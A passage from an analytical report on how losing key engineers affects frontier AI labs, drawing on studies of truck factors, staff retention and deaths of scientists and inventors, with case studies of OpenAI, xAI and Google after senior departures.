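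|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avaya | 130 | 209 | 642 | 797 |
| Chromium, original study | 132 | 194 | 444 | 709 |
| Chromium, repeat study | 194 | 268 | 682 | 700 |

A project loses relatively little in an ordinary quarter, but in a very bad one it may lose about three or four times the average. Nassif and Robillard found the same general pattern in the other projects they studied, some of which had even more extreme quarters. They also found that abandoned files often stayed in use for a long time without anyone working on them. This isn't always a problem, since a file that works may never need changing.

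The exact figures are less reliable than the pattern. Rigby and colleagues had only eight quarters of data for Avaya and 17 for Chromium, so they had to estimate a one-in-twenty event from a curve fitted to very few points. The repeat study covered a somewhat different period of Chromium's history, and its estimate of the knowledge at risk was about 50% higher.

Rigby and colleagues also simulated losses in which the same number of developers left each quarter but were chosen at random. The real losses differed from the simulated ones, which Nassif and Robillard take as a sign that developers who had contributed more were less likely to leave. Rigby and colleagues concluded that the truck factor exaggerates the likely loss. That may not apply to frontier labs, because their rivals have strong reason to make their best offers to the people who know the most.

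The same records can help a manager choose a successor. The researchers built a method that suggested who should take over an abandoned file, based on who had worked on related files. Its suggestions were correct 48% of the time at Avaya and 34% at Chromium, and the researchers estimated that using successors could cut the risk of loss by up to 15%.

### From code to a frontier lab

No frontier lab publishes its truck factor or any other measure of how much it depends on particular people. Outsiders can't calculate one because the code is private. A lab could calculate one from its own records, although authorship is harder to interpret when engineers submit code that an AI system wrote.

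More seriously, authorship scores miss research taste and the memory of past faults. For example, someone could have recognised SmolLM3's shuffling fault without having written any of the code involved. One developer told Avelino and colleagues that the truck factor is mostly about institutional memory, and that no automatic system could account for the loss of that memory unless all of a project's communication were public.

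A low truck factor for a lab's code would be a good reason to worry, but a high one would be weaker evidence of safety, because twenty people might know the code while only two could tell whether a strange training curve was dangerous.

### Names on papers

Outsiders can't see a lab's code, so they often start with the author lists of its technical papers. DeepSeek's lists are unusually informative because the company has published a series of papers. Of the 356 authors in the Hoover Institution update, 31 (about 9%) appear on all seven papers. Zegart and Johnston had also identified a core of 31 in 2025, so the core seems to have stayed stable while the number of people around it grew quickly.

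Those 31 have probably seen more of DeepSeek's development than anyone else, but the number of people the company can't do without could be higher or lower. The core leaves out an important engineer who joined for the third paper and includes someone who had a minor role throughout. The lists also don't show whose knowledge overlaps. The company is much more exposed to departures if each of the 31 looks after a different part of the system than if any five of them could train a model together.

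Author lists can also show how many early contributors have left. The paper on AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, lists 29 authors, and 13 of them had left by August 2026, according to Zeki's analysis. Nolan cites a *Financial Times* report that DeepMind had moved most of the paper's authors to other work during the preceding year. The project may therefore have fewer experienced people working on it than the 16 remaining authors would suggest. Colleagues can still ask those who moved to other teams for help, at least while they remember the details.

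Founders are easier to track, and how many stay varies a great deal between companies. In October 2026, Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names all seven co-founders as the initial members of the company that will hold its special founder share, so all seven evidently still have a stake in running Anthropic. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that four co-founders left Thinking Machines, a younger AI start-up, within about a year. But counting founders gives only a rough idea of how many early core contributors remain.

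### Headcounts

Anthropic recently had roughly 5,300 employees, estimated by dividing its revenue by its revenue per employee. Revenue figures from the S-1, collected by the research firm Sacra, add up to about $35.3 billion for the twelve months to September 2026. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, gives revenue per employee as $6.6 million, based on the latest twelve months of revenue and the most recently reported headcount.

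According to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, Anthropic grew from 85 employees at the start of 2023 to 300 by late that year. OpenAI grew from 375 to 770 over much the same period. Even if all 85 of Anthropic's early employees had stayed, they would now be less than 2% of its staff, and only some of them ever worked on training models.

Zeki's figures show the same pattern for technical staff. Since 2022, research and engineering headcount has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at Google DeepMind. At Anthropic's rate, a team of 100 becomes a team of 252 in a year, so about 60% of its members joined within the past year, even if nobody leaves. The share is about 49% at OpenAI and 21% at DeepMind. AI engineers probably learn faster than nuclear weapons designers, who needed about five years to become useful, but very few people at the newer labs have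 been there that long.

A lab that grows rapidly can employ thousands of people and still have only a handful who remember why it made its early decisions. This doesn't necessarily make the lab more fragile, because new staff give experienced engineers more people to teach, and many arrive from other labs already knowing how to train models. The oldest systems also matter less once the lab has replaced them. Anthropic deliberately slowed its hiring in 2024 after reaching about 950 people, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against growing too fast, saying that "talent density beats talent mass" (Guo, Ao and colleagues, 2026, *Anthropic*). A small, very capable team may well do better research, but each person in it is likely to be harder to replace.

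### Retention rates

The most widely quoted comparison of staff retention at AI labs comes from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm whose software tracks more than 650 million professionals and 80 million organisations. SignalFire checked how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the company two years later. The retention rate was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta, as reported in TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

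Anthropic's two-point lead over DeepMind means very little. Anthropic had only 85 employees at the start of 2023, so SignalFire can't have followed many more than a hundred people there, and two percentage points is about two people. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is much wider and harder to attribute to chance.

The comparison also leaves out many early engineers. OpenAI started in 2015 and DeepMind in 2010, so most of the engineers who built their first systems joined before 2021 and aren't in the sample. The rates cover employees in general, so an accountant counts as much as someone who runs training. This kind of tracking also relies heavily on public profiles, such as LinkedIn profiles, which some people update late and others don't have.

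SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse, as Fortune (2025) reported. Some of this difference is due to company size, because a larger company has more engineers who could leave. SignalFire said it expected some of the imbalance, since Anthropic was a fashionable new start-up and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff.

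Zeki's more recent analysis, which comes from a data company rather than an investor, compares the number of people joining with the number leaving. In 2025 Anthropic gained 22 researchers and engineers for each one it lost, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta three. At DeepMind the ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026. These estimates vary with the method. SignalFire put Meta's ratio at two to one in the year to August 2025, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025).

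A high ratio of hires to departures can come from fast hiring as easily as from few departures. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 engineers and lose 50 in a year. If one hires 100 people and the other hires 1,100, their ratios are 2 to 1 and 22 to 1, but they may have lost the same amount of knowledge.

The same problem affects Zeki's finding that DeepMind is losing ground in language models. Specialists in language models and in systems that also handle images or sound made up 19.2% of the people who left over the past year and 15.6% of those who joined. But if about two people joined for each one who left, around 31 of these specialists arrived for every 19 who left, so DeepMind probably ended the year with more of them. Whether it also ended with more knowledge depends on who left and what they had worked on, which public data can't show.

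Zeki's count of researchers and engineers also excludes managers and executives. That makes sense for studying the job market, but it is a serious gap here because labs that grow this fast often put their early engineers in charge of teams.

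## What studies find when a key person leaves

Counts of joiners and leavers don't measure how much a departure harms a lab. Comparing a team's work before and after someone leaves is also misleading, since people often leave because a project is going badly. Suppose an engineer resigns and the lab's next model disappoints. The departure may have hurt the model, but the engineer may also have left because they saw the problems coming, or a quarrel over strategy may have caused both. Departures can also look harmless when they aren't, for instance if managers mostly push out people who were doing poor work.

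To isolate the effect of losing a colleague, economists study departures whose timing had nothing to do with the work, mainly sudden deaths and, in one case, a government's mass dismissal of scientists. They compare the colleagues left behind with similar people who lost nobody. If the first group goes from ten papers a year to nine, and the second from ten to 9.8, they attribute a fall of 0.8 papers to the loss and the other 0.2 to whatever affected both groups. This method, called difference-in-differences, only works if the two groups' output would otherwise have changed in the same way, so researchers check that it did before the loss.

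A sudden death should harm a team more than a resignation in two respects. Poege, Gaessler and colleagues (2022) studied deaths in *Filling the Gap* partly because a good deal of knowledge still flows between former collaborators after one of them changes employer. A sudden death also leaves no notice period in which to hand over work. But it doesn't give a competitor a new employee, as a resignation can.

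### Close collaborators

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, followed the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly. They started with 10,349 leading scientists, chosen for achievements such as citations, research funding and prizes. They kept those who died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still doing research, and excluded anyone whose colleagues could have expected the death. The 112 had 5,267 co-authors in American medical schools.

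Azoulay and colleagues counted the co-authors' papers, giving more weight to those in frequently cited journals, and found that this measure of output fell by 5–8%. The lower figure excludes papers written with the star, so the loss of joint work can't be the whole explanation. The fall became statistically clear only after three or four years, and output showed no sign of recovering. They suggest that co-authors took a while to use up the star's last ideas, and that some felt the absence only when they next applied for a grant.

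Most of the co-authors weren't working with the star at the time. On average, their last joint paper had come out nine years earlier. Frequent and recent collaborators lost slightly more than the others, but the difference could easily be chance. Former students of the star lost no more than anyone else, and neither did co-authors of stars who had sat on funding panels, so patronage doesn't seem to explain the fall. The fall was larger among co-authors who worked on the most similar topics. The researchers concluded that the co-authors had mainly lost a source of ideas, though they admit that the evidence is circumstantial. Such a loss would include the star's research taste, since a colleague's judgment is useful even to people who rarely write papers with that colleague.

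Very few engineers are comparable to those 112 scientists. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-specific capital and innovation*, studied ordinary inventors by linking American patents to tax records. They identified 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger, and matched each to a living inventor of the same age with the same number of patent applications. They then compared about 14,000 surviving co-inventors of those who had died with about 13,000 co-inventors of the living matches.

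Eight years after the death, the survivors were earning 4% less than they otherwise would have, or about $7,000 a year. Their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15% lower. The gap opened gradually, which suggests that the loss went well beyond the disruption of the pair's unfinished work.

Much of the loss was in patents the two inventors would have produced together, and it was larger when they had worked together more. Jaravel and colleagues attribute it to team-specific capital, which means skills, experience and knowledge that are useful only within one collaboration. They found that a partnership becomes more valuable as people complete projects together, after testing whether some pairs were simply well suited from the start. Two engineers who have spent years diagnosing failed training runs together probably have similar capital. If one leaves, some of what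 the other knows becomes less useful.

Jaravel's inventors therefore lost mainly a working partnership, while Azoulay's scientists seem to have lost ideas even when the partnership was long over. Evidence from the 1930s is closer to the inventors' case. In the draft paper *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2009) studied the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists and estimated that losing a co-author of average quality made physicists 13% less productive and chemists 16.5%. Scientists who hadn't written anything with the dismissed colleague in the previous four years did not become less productive.

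### People who only shared a workplace

In April 1933 the new German government passed a law expelling Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which employed most professors. Within two years, universities had lost 13.6% of their physicists, 13.1% of their chemists and 18.3% of their mathematicians. The losses included Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. Some departments lost several people and others lost nobody, for reasons unrelated to how productive the remaining staff were.

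Waldinger traced everyone who taught these subjects at Germany's 33 universities from 1925 to 1938. To his surprise, the scientists who stayed in the affected departments did no worse than those elsewhere, unless they had also lost a co-author. This was still true when he counted only colleagues in the same specialism, such as theoretical physics. The published version, Waldinger (2012), adds that losing even very high-quality scientists didn't reduce their local colleagues' output.

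Jaravel and colleagues reached a similar result for companies. They studied fellow inventors at the company who had never shared a patent with the person who died, and ruled out general disruption of the company as the main cause of the losses. They focused on companies with fewer than 2,000 employees, where a death should be most disruptive.

Even close collaborators may stay productive if their employer responds well. Poege and colleagues studied 845 inventors in Germany who died at 60 or younger while in full-time work. Over the next five years, their collaborators filed about 2% fewer patents than a matched group, and the fall became clear only in the third year. Collaborators at other employers filed about 5% fewer, but those at the same employer showed no decline. They were also less likely to move to another company and more likely to be promoted within a year, mainly if the inventor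 who died had held a senior post.

The researchers think that employers needed to fill the gap quickly, so they gave the remaining collaborators better jobs and more resources, which made up for what they had lost. The researchers couldn't observe the resources directly. People at the same company may also have still had the inventor's files, equipment and other teammates, which would have reduced the loss.

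These results are reassuring for an employer, but they measure only the output of the people left behind and omit the work the missing person would have done alone or with others. If a team of five loses its best member and the other four carry on as before, such a study finds no effect, even though the team is producing at least a fifth less.

### Whole departments and fields

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, measured the total loss from the dismissals and compared it with the loss from Allied bombing of university buildings during the Second World War. Losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output normally varies), and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect didn't last.

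This doesn't contradict his earlier result. The departments declined because many of the people who left were outstanding, even though those who stayed were no less productive than before. The decline may also have lasted so long because the departments couldn't fill most of the vacant posts quickly. A well-funded lab can usually hire faster than a German university could in 1933, though perhaps not people as good as those who left.

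A research field can recover from the loss of a key person better than any department in it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and the 3,076 narrow subfields they had worked in. After a death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than collaborators in matched subfields where the star was still alive. Scientists who had not collaborated with the star published 8.6% more, which fully offset the decrease within five years.

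Most of the newcomers were outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than the star's established competitors. They worked on its central questions but drew on more recent research from other fields, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. The stars hadn't kept them out by controlling money or journals, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a funding panel and another three had edited a journal. The researchers think outsiders hadn't wanted to challenge such a prominent figure.

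An early engineer can have the same influence inside a company. If colleagues defer to the person who designed the training system, a bad design choice may survive for years, and that person's departure could make it easier to change. Nobody has measured how often this happens. The recovery in the life sciences took place across a whole field, but a company can't count on outsiders to revive its research unless it hires them, and some of them may work for its rivals.

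### Knowledge that stays in the organisation

A different line of research starts from the organisation rather than the person, and asks how much of its experience it keeps as staff come and go. The classic study is by Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*. They used production records from American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, during the Second World War. The yards needed fewer hours per ship as they gained experience. Economists had usually assumed that every ship a yard had ever built counted equally towards this experience, but Argote and colleagues allowed older experience to fade:

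K(t) = λ × K(t − 1) + q(t)

K(t) is the yard's stock of knowledge in month t, and q(t) is its output that month. λ (lambda) is the share of the previous month's knowledge that the yard keeps, so a λ of 1 means it loses none.

The estimate of λ was about 0.75, which means that a yard lost about a quarter of its knowledge every month. A yard that had 100 units of knowledge and stopped building ships (q = 0) would have 75 units after one month, about 56 after two, and about 3 after a year (100 × 0.75¹²).

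Thompson (2007) studied the same shipyards in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* and estimated the loss at only about 4–6% a month. At 5%, the idle yard would still have 100 × 0.95¹², or about 54 units, after a year, whereas by the earlier study's estimate it would have lost nearly everything. The estimate is fragile because researchers can't observe K and have to infer it from productivity. Anything else that slows production, such as a switch to a different kind of ship, can look like forgetting.

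λ also does not measure the effect of people leaving. Argote and colleagues found that the rates at which workers joined and left did not explain the yards' productivity. The yards had divided shipbuilding into simple, standard tasks that new workers could learn quickly. Knowledge can also fade without anyone leaving, because people forget or because the work changes and old experience becomes less relevant.

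A study of a modern car factory shows how an organisation can keep what its workers learn. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, used records of defects on nearly 200,000 cars over one production year. The average number of defects per car fell by about 70% in the first eight weeks. The plant then started a second shift, whose workers hadn't been through those weeks, yet their defect rate was about as low as the first shift's from the start. By then, the solutions to the problems workers had found were part of the plant's equipment and procedures. Absences among experienced workers also made little difference to the defect rate.

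Frontier labs can also turn some of their work into procedures, as Meta did when it automated crash recovery for Llama 3. But the car plant made the same product thousands of times a week and could check whether each fix had worked by counting defects. A lab may do only a few full-size training runs a year, each different from the last, so it has far fewer chances to turn what its engineers learn into a procedure.

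### What the new employer gains

Companies can acquire knowledge by recruiting people who already have it, which economists call learning by hiring. *Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2011) measured how often companies' patents cited the earlier inventions of people they had just hired. Citations rose by about 219% on average, compared with citations to similar inventions whose inventors hadn't moved. Almost half of the increase came from the recruits building on their own earlier work. Their share of the effect stayed high for years, although the researchers had expected it to fall as colleagues learned from them, so the companies still depended on the recruits for much of the knowledge they had brought.

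What a company gains from a hire also depends on what it already knows. In *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), Song, Almeida and Wu studied engineers who moved from American semiconductor companies to foreign ones. The new employer was more likely to build on an engineer's knowledge when it was far from the company's own expertise and outside its main line of work. If the same holds for AI labs, a lab that is catching up should learn more from a recruit than a leading lab that hires from a close rival for much the same job.

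Recruits may also perform worse after a move. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) tested this in *Can They Take It With Them?*, a study of 1,052 star analysts at 78 investment banks between 1988 and 1996. Analysts seemed a good test because their work looks individual. They study companies and recommend shares, and a magazine ranks them every year by polling clients. Analysts who changed banks performed worse immediately and, on average, still did five years later.

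How much the analysts' performance fell depended on where they went and with whom. Those who moved alone, or to a bank with weaker research and sales operations, declined the most. Those who moved between equally capable banks declined for about two years. Those who moved to a stronger bank or took teammates along showed no significant decline. Part of what had looked like personal ability evidently depended on the old bank's resources and colleagues. However, the analysts chose to move, and some may have done so because they expected their ranking to slip, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from deaths.

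Bankruptcies are closer to an experiment because they force people out whether or not they wanted to leave. *Teams and Bankruptcy*, by Baghai, Silva and Ye, found that American inventors who had depended on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt. But inventors who had worked together often moved to the same new company, and those who did became more productive. The results for both analysts and inventors suggest that a group that moves together can keep knowledge its members would lose if they separated.

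Direct evidence on AI researchers is limited. Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, studied AI professors who left American universities, many of them for industry, between 2004 and 2018. Students at the universities they left later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. Gofman and Jin favor the explanation that the students had learned less about AI. The effect was significant for professors of deep learning, the branch of AI behind today's language models. However, this is a loss to teaching and provides little evidence about teams of experienced engineers. More recent work, such as Zeki's analysis and the Hoover Institution's update on DeepSeek, tracks where AI researchers have gone but not how their old teams performed without them.

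### From these studies to AI labs

Papers and patents are poor measures of the work that matters most in a training run. An engineer who recognises a faulty data shuffle within an hour saves a great deal of computing, but patent and publication counts would not include that work. The studies are still some guide to which losses to expect, though how useful a guide depends on three differences between these settings and a frontier lab.

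Team size is one reason for caution in applying these studies to AI labs. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin warn against applying their results to fields such as particle physics, where very large teams do the work, and a frontier lab resembles particle physics more than a biology laboratory. As a rough calculation, if an engineer leaves and ten close collaborators each become 15% less productive, as the inventors in Jaravel's study eventually did, the lab loses the equivalent of 2.5 people's work, 1.5 from the collaborators and 1 from the engineer. That is 5% of a technical staff of 50 but only 0.25% of a staff of 1,000.

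The calculation doesn't apply to someone whose departure could halt training, such as the only author of the program that launches training runs. Averages over thousands of inventors are a poor guide to such cases, because most inventors aren't in that position. A large lab therefore has less reason than a small one to worry about the average departure, but losing one particular person can hurt it just as much.

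AI also changes much faster than medicine or manufacturing, so the loss from a departure most plausibly arrives earlier and fades faster. In the studies of deaths, losses took about three years to become clear, partly because grants in the life sciences last three to five years. A lab that starts a new run every few months has no such funding to delay the effect. A frontier lab also replaces its models several times in three years, which makes much of what a departing engineer knew about the old system obsolete. Research taste and good working partnerships are exceptions, because they remain useful when the technology changes.

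The third difference is that AI labs depend on computing power. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang cautioned that collaboration may work differently in fields that rely heavily on expensive equipment. Waldinger's finding that scientists mattered more than buildings comes from the 1930s and 1940s, when a physicist needed much less equipment than an AI researcher does now. Mertens and colleagues found that compute mattered far more than know-how at the frontier, and a departing engineer can't take the chips. This protects the old employer and limits what the engineer can do at a smaller company, much as analysts did worse at weaker banks. The protection is weaker when the engineer joins a rival with just as many chips. Losing someone with good judgment also does more harm where mistakes waste expensive equipment.

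Departures from AI labs also tend to come in groups, whereas the deaths in these studies mostly came one at a time. The German inventors' employers could promote somebody who had worked with the person they lost. A lab can do the same after one resignation, but not if the obvious successor leaves as well. If the group goes to the same rival, its members keep the working partnerships that a lone recruit would have to rebuild. On this evidence, losing five close collaborators together to a well-equipped competitor should harm a lab considerably more than losing five people from different teams.

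## AI labs after their early engineers left

OpenAI, xAI, Google and Meta have all lost people who built important parts of their AI systems. The models each lab released afterwards are public, so outsiders can check whether the lab fell behind, but they can't know what it would have released if those people had stayed.

Two organisations test models from all the main labs. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index. That index combined ten tests when a Google model topped it in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

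Artificial Analysis (2026) drops tests once they become too easy, as it did in September, so a model's score can fall without the model getting worse. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57 in February, but in July *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that only Anthropic and OpenAI had reached 51 before June. A lab's rank on a given date is therefore a safer measure than the change in its score over several months.

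### OpenAI after Anthropic's founders left

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, resigned in December 2020. According to Guo and colleagues, 14 other researchers eventually followed him to Anthropic, including his sister Daniela, who had been vice-president of safety and policy. Studies of inventors and analysts suggest that this kind of group exit should do the most harm.

Several of the group had been central to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Tom Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had led research on scaling laws, the curves engineers use to predict a large model's loss from small training runs. The group disagreed with OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Amodei later said its members "really trusted each other" and believed that more computing power would keep improving the models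 and that safety needed separate work.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it topped Epoch AI's index for about a year. No model since has led for a third as long. OpenAI therefore kept its lead after losing 15 people, including some who had built its best model at the time, although GPT-4 might have arrived sooner with their help. The company had Microsoft's money and cloud computers, and it had kept most of GPT-3's 31 authors. Two of the best known, Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, stayed until 2024.

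The departure also gave OpenAI a new competitor. Anthropic began private tests of its model, Claude, in April 2022 and opened limited access in March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out. A year later it released the Claude 3 models, which did better than GPT-4 on tests of maths, document questions and scientific diagrams. Anthropic had taken about three years from its founding to catch up. Its founders knew how to build a model like GPT-3, but they also had to raise money, hire staff and find chips, and OpenAI was meanwhile improving its own models.

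### OpenAI after the senior exits of 2024

Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, left in May 2024. John Schulman, another co-founder, who had led post-training, moved to Anthropic in August. Three more leaders announced their departures on one day in September: chief technology officer Mira Murati, chief research officer Bob McGrew, and research vice-president Barret Zoph. Radford, the first author of the original GPT paper, left in December.

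OpenAI stayed at or near the top. About two weeks before the September announcements, it had released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The full version, o1, led Epoch AI's index from December 2024 until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it at the end of March 2025. OpenAI's o3 took the lead back about two weeks later. These results are weak evidence that OpenAI didn't need the people who left, because it did much of the research behind o1 and o3 before they left and had already announced o3 in December 2024.

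GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a better test. It scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index, about three points more than o3. In November, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.4, compared with 149.8 for OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.1. According to Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026), OpenAI declared a "code red". OpenAI caught up in December with GPT-5.2 and was ahead again by the end of April 2026.

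OpenAI may still have lost ground in pretraining. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis wrote that the company had overcome its "pre-training issues", so it evidently had some. Radford was best known for his work on pretraining, and the timing would fit a loss of know-how, but nobody has shown a connection. This sort of loss may not show up in a model's overall score if better post-training makes up for it.

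The new reasoning models also changed which knowledge mattered. Since they appeared, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Some of what the departing leaders knew about building GPT-4 would have lost its value by 2025 even if they had all stayed.

### xAI's founders leave

xAI had twelve founders, counting Elon Musk, and the other eleven had all left by 30 March 2026. Kyle Kosic, who oversaw infrastructure, went to OpenAI in mid-2024. Christian Szegedy, a former Google engineer, left in February 2025, and Babuschkin, who had written many of the tools for running training, left that August. Greg Yang stepped down in January 2026 because of illness.

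Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team, and Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety, left within about a day of each other in February, bringing the departures to six of the twelve founders. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, counted at least six other researchers who had left in the same few weeks. Toby Pohlen followed at the end of the month. By 26 March only one of the eleven founders besides Elon Musk remained, and four days later he had left too, according to *xAI*, the Chinese news site DoNews' list of its stories about the company.

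The table compares xAI with three other labs on Epoch AI's index. It shows each lab's leading model at the end of July 2025, when only two of xAI's founders had left, and at the end of April 2026, a month after the last founder left. It excludes OpenAI's more expensive Pro models.

| Lab | July 2025 | April 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: 143.1 | Claude Opus 4.7: 156.3 | 13.2 |
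| OpenAI | o3: 147.1 | GPT-5.5: 158.6 | 11.5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 146.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 155.1 | 8.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4: 147.1 | Grok 4.3: 148.9 | 1.8 |

xAI went from level with OpenAI to almost ten points behind, which is about eight months of progress at the recent pace. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.3 is uncertain, with a range from 146.2 to 155.3, but even the top of that range is below GPT-5.5's score.

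The dates fit poorly with the idea that the founders' exits caused xAI to fall behind. Nine of the twelve founders were still there at the start of 2026, more than halfway through the period in which it fell behind. xAI released Grok 4.3 less than three weeks after the last founder left, and several founders were probably there for much of the work on it.

xAI also seems to have been getting less out of its computing power than OpenAI well before most of the founders left. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than seven times as many as GPT-5. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored about three points higher. Epoch AI labels both compute estimates speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different, but a shortage of chips is an unlikely reason for xAI's trouble.

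Some of the founders may have left because xAI was already struggling. Nolan mentions reports of tension over technical demands and the pace of product development. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that xAI's own staff often used Anthropic's Claude for coding. xAI also merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in early February, just before Wu and Ba left, and then reorganised into four teams. Musk later brought in staff from SpaceX and Tesla.

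In March Musk wrote that he hadn't built xAI properly the first time, and that the company was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". If he was right about the original design, much of what the founders knew about it was of little use to their successors. But engineers also rebuild working systems when nobody remaining understands them well enough to change them safely. If that happened at xAI, the rebuilding was one consequence of losing the founders. Musk's remarks fit either explanation, and he had an obvious reason to blame people who had gone.

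### xAI's recovery

In June 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, called xAI "kind of a failure" because its founding team had left, according to TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"*. Less than three weeks later the company, by then renamed SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5. The model scored 16 points more than Grok 4.3 on the Intelligence Index and placed fourth, behind two Anthropic models and one from OpenAI, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026).

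Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it a score of 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (63) and Claude Fable 5 (62). The company had gone from far behind the leaders to almost level with them within five months of losing its last co-founder other than Musk.

On a test of factual knowledge, Grok 4.5 answered 52% of questions correctly, up from 35% for Grok 4.3. But its hallucination rate, which is how often a model makes up an answer when it lacks the correct one, rose from 25% to 54%. Artificial Analysis says this pattern is common in larger models, so the increase isn't a clear sign of lost expertise.

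Computing power contributed to the recovery. Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, or adjustable weights, three times as many as the model before it. SpaceXAI had so many chips that in May it agreed to share more than 220,000 of them with Anthropic, according to DoNews. But xAI also had plenty of chips when it fell behind, so computing power alone can't explain both the decline and the recovery.

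The company had also found a new source of know-how in Cursor, a coding company whose engineers had already trained their own model, Composer 2. SpaceX announced a partnership with Cursor in April, said in June that it would buy the company, and completed the purchase on 15 August. SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor, as Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026) reported. Grok 4.5 was especially strong at coding, and matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 when each model ran as a coding agent in its own company's software.

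The recovery is good evidence that a rich lab can quickly replace the people who built its first systems, or at least enough of what they knew. It doesn't show that their knowledge was unimportant, because SpaceX spent heavily to bring in another experienced team. A lab with less money and computing power might have recovered much more slowly.

When Musk first addressed Cursor's staff, on the day the purchase closed, he said that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. Three days earlier, Grok 4.6 had tied with OpenAI's best model. Both may be true, because Musk's complaint was partly that Grok didn't lead its market, according to Pearl's account of the same report, and a model can do well on tests long before it wins customers. Musk was also trying to motivate a new team, and the report is based on five unnamed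 insiders.

The company may already be losing some of the knowledge it recently acquired. The same report found that 45 Cursor employees had left since April, although new hires outnumbered them. In November the company laid off around 60 people, most of the team behind Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. Those cuts are unlikely to affect Grok's scores on language and coding tests, but the company may have few people left who know how its video models work if it later wants to improve them.

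### Google after Shazeer and Jumper left

Noam Shazeer, who jointly led Google's Gemini models, announced in June 2026 that he was moving to OpenAI. He had first joined Google in 2000. *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026) credits him with a key role in developing Google's large language systems and mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a network processes each piece of text.

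John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the AlphaFold protein system, left for Anthropic the same week, Southern reported in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (2026). Two other AlphaFold veterans, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also joined Anthropic.

On 5 August, Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist and a Google employee since 1999, left to start a company with three colleagues. The same day, Demis Hassabis gave up the day-to-day running of DeepMind to become chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Cai reports in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* that Alphabet's shares fell 4% after the news. The fall doesn't measure the value of Dean's knowledge, because investors were also reacting to the change of leadership, and Google's newest flagship model was already late.

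Google's Gemini 3 beat its rivals in late 2025, and in February 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro led the Intelligence Index by four points. Epoch AI rated it roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out two weeks earlier. In May Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised to release it in June. Google missed that target and another in mid-July, and still hadn't released the model in early August. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) described the model as months behind schedule.

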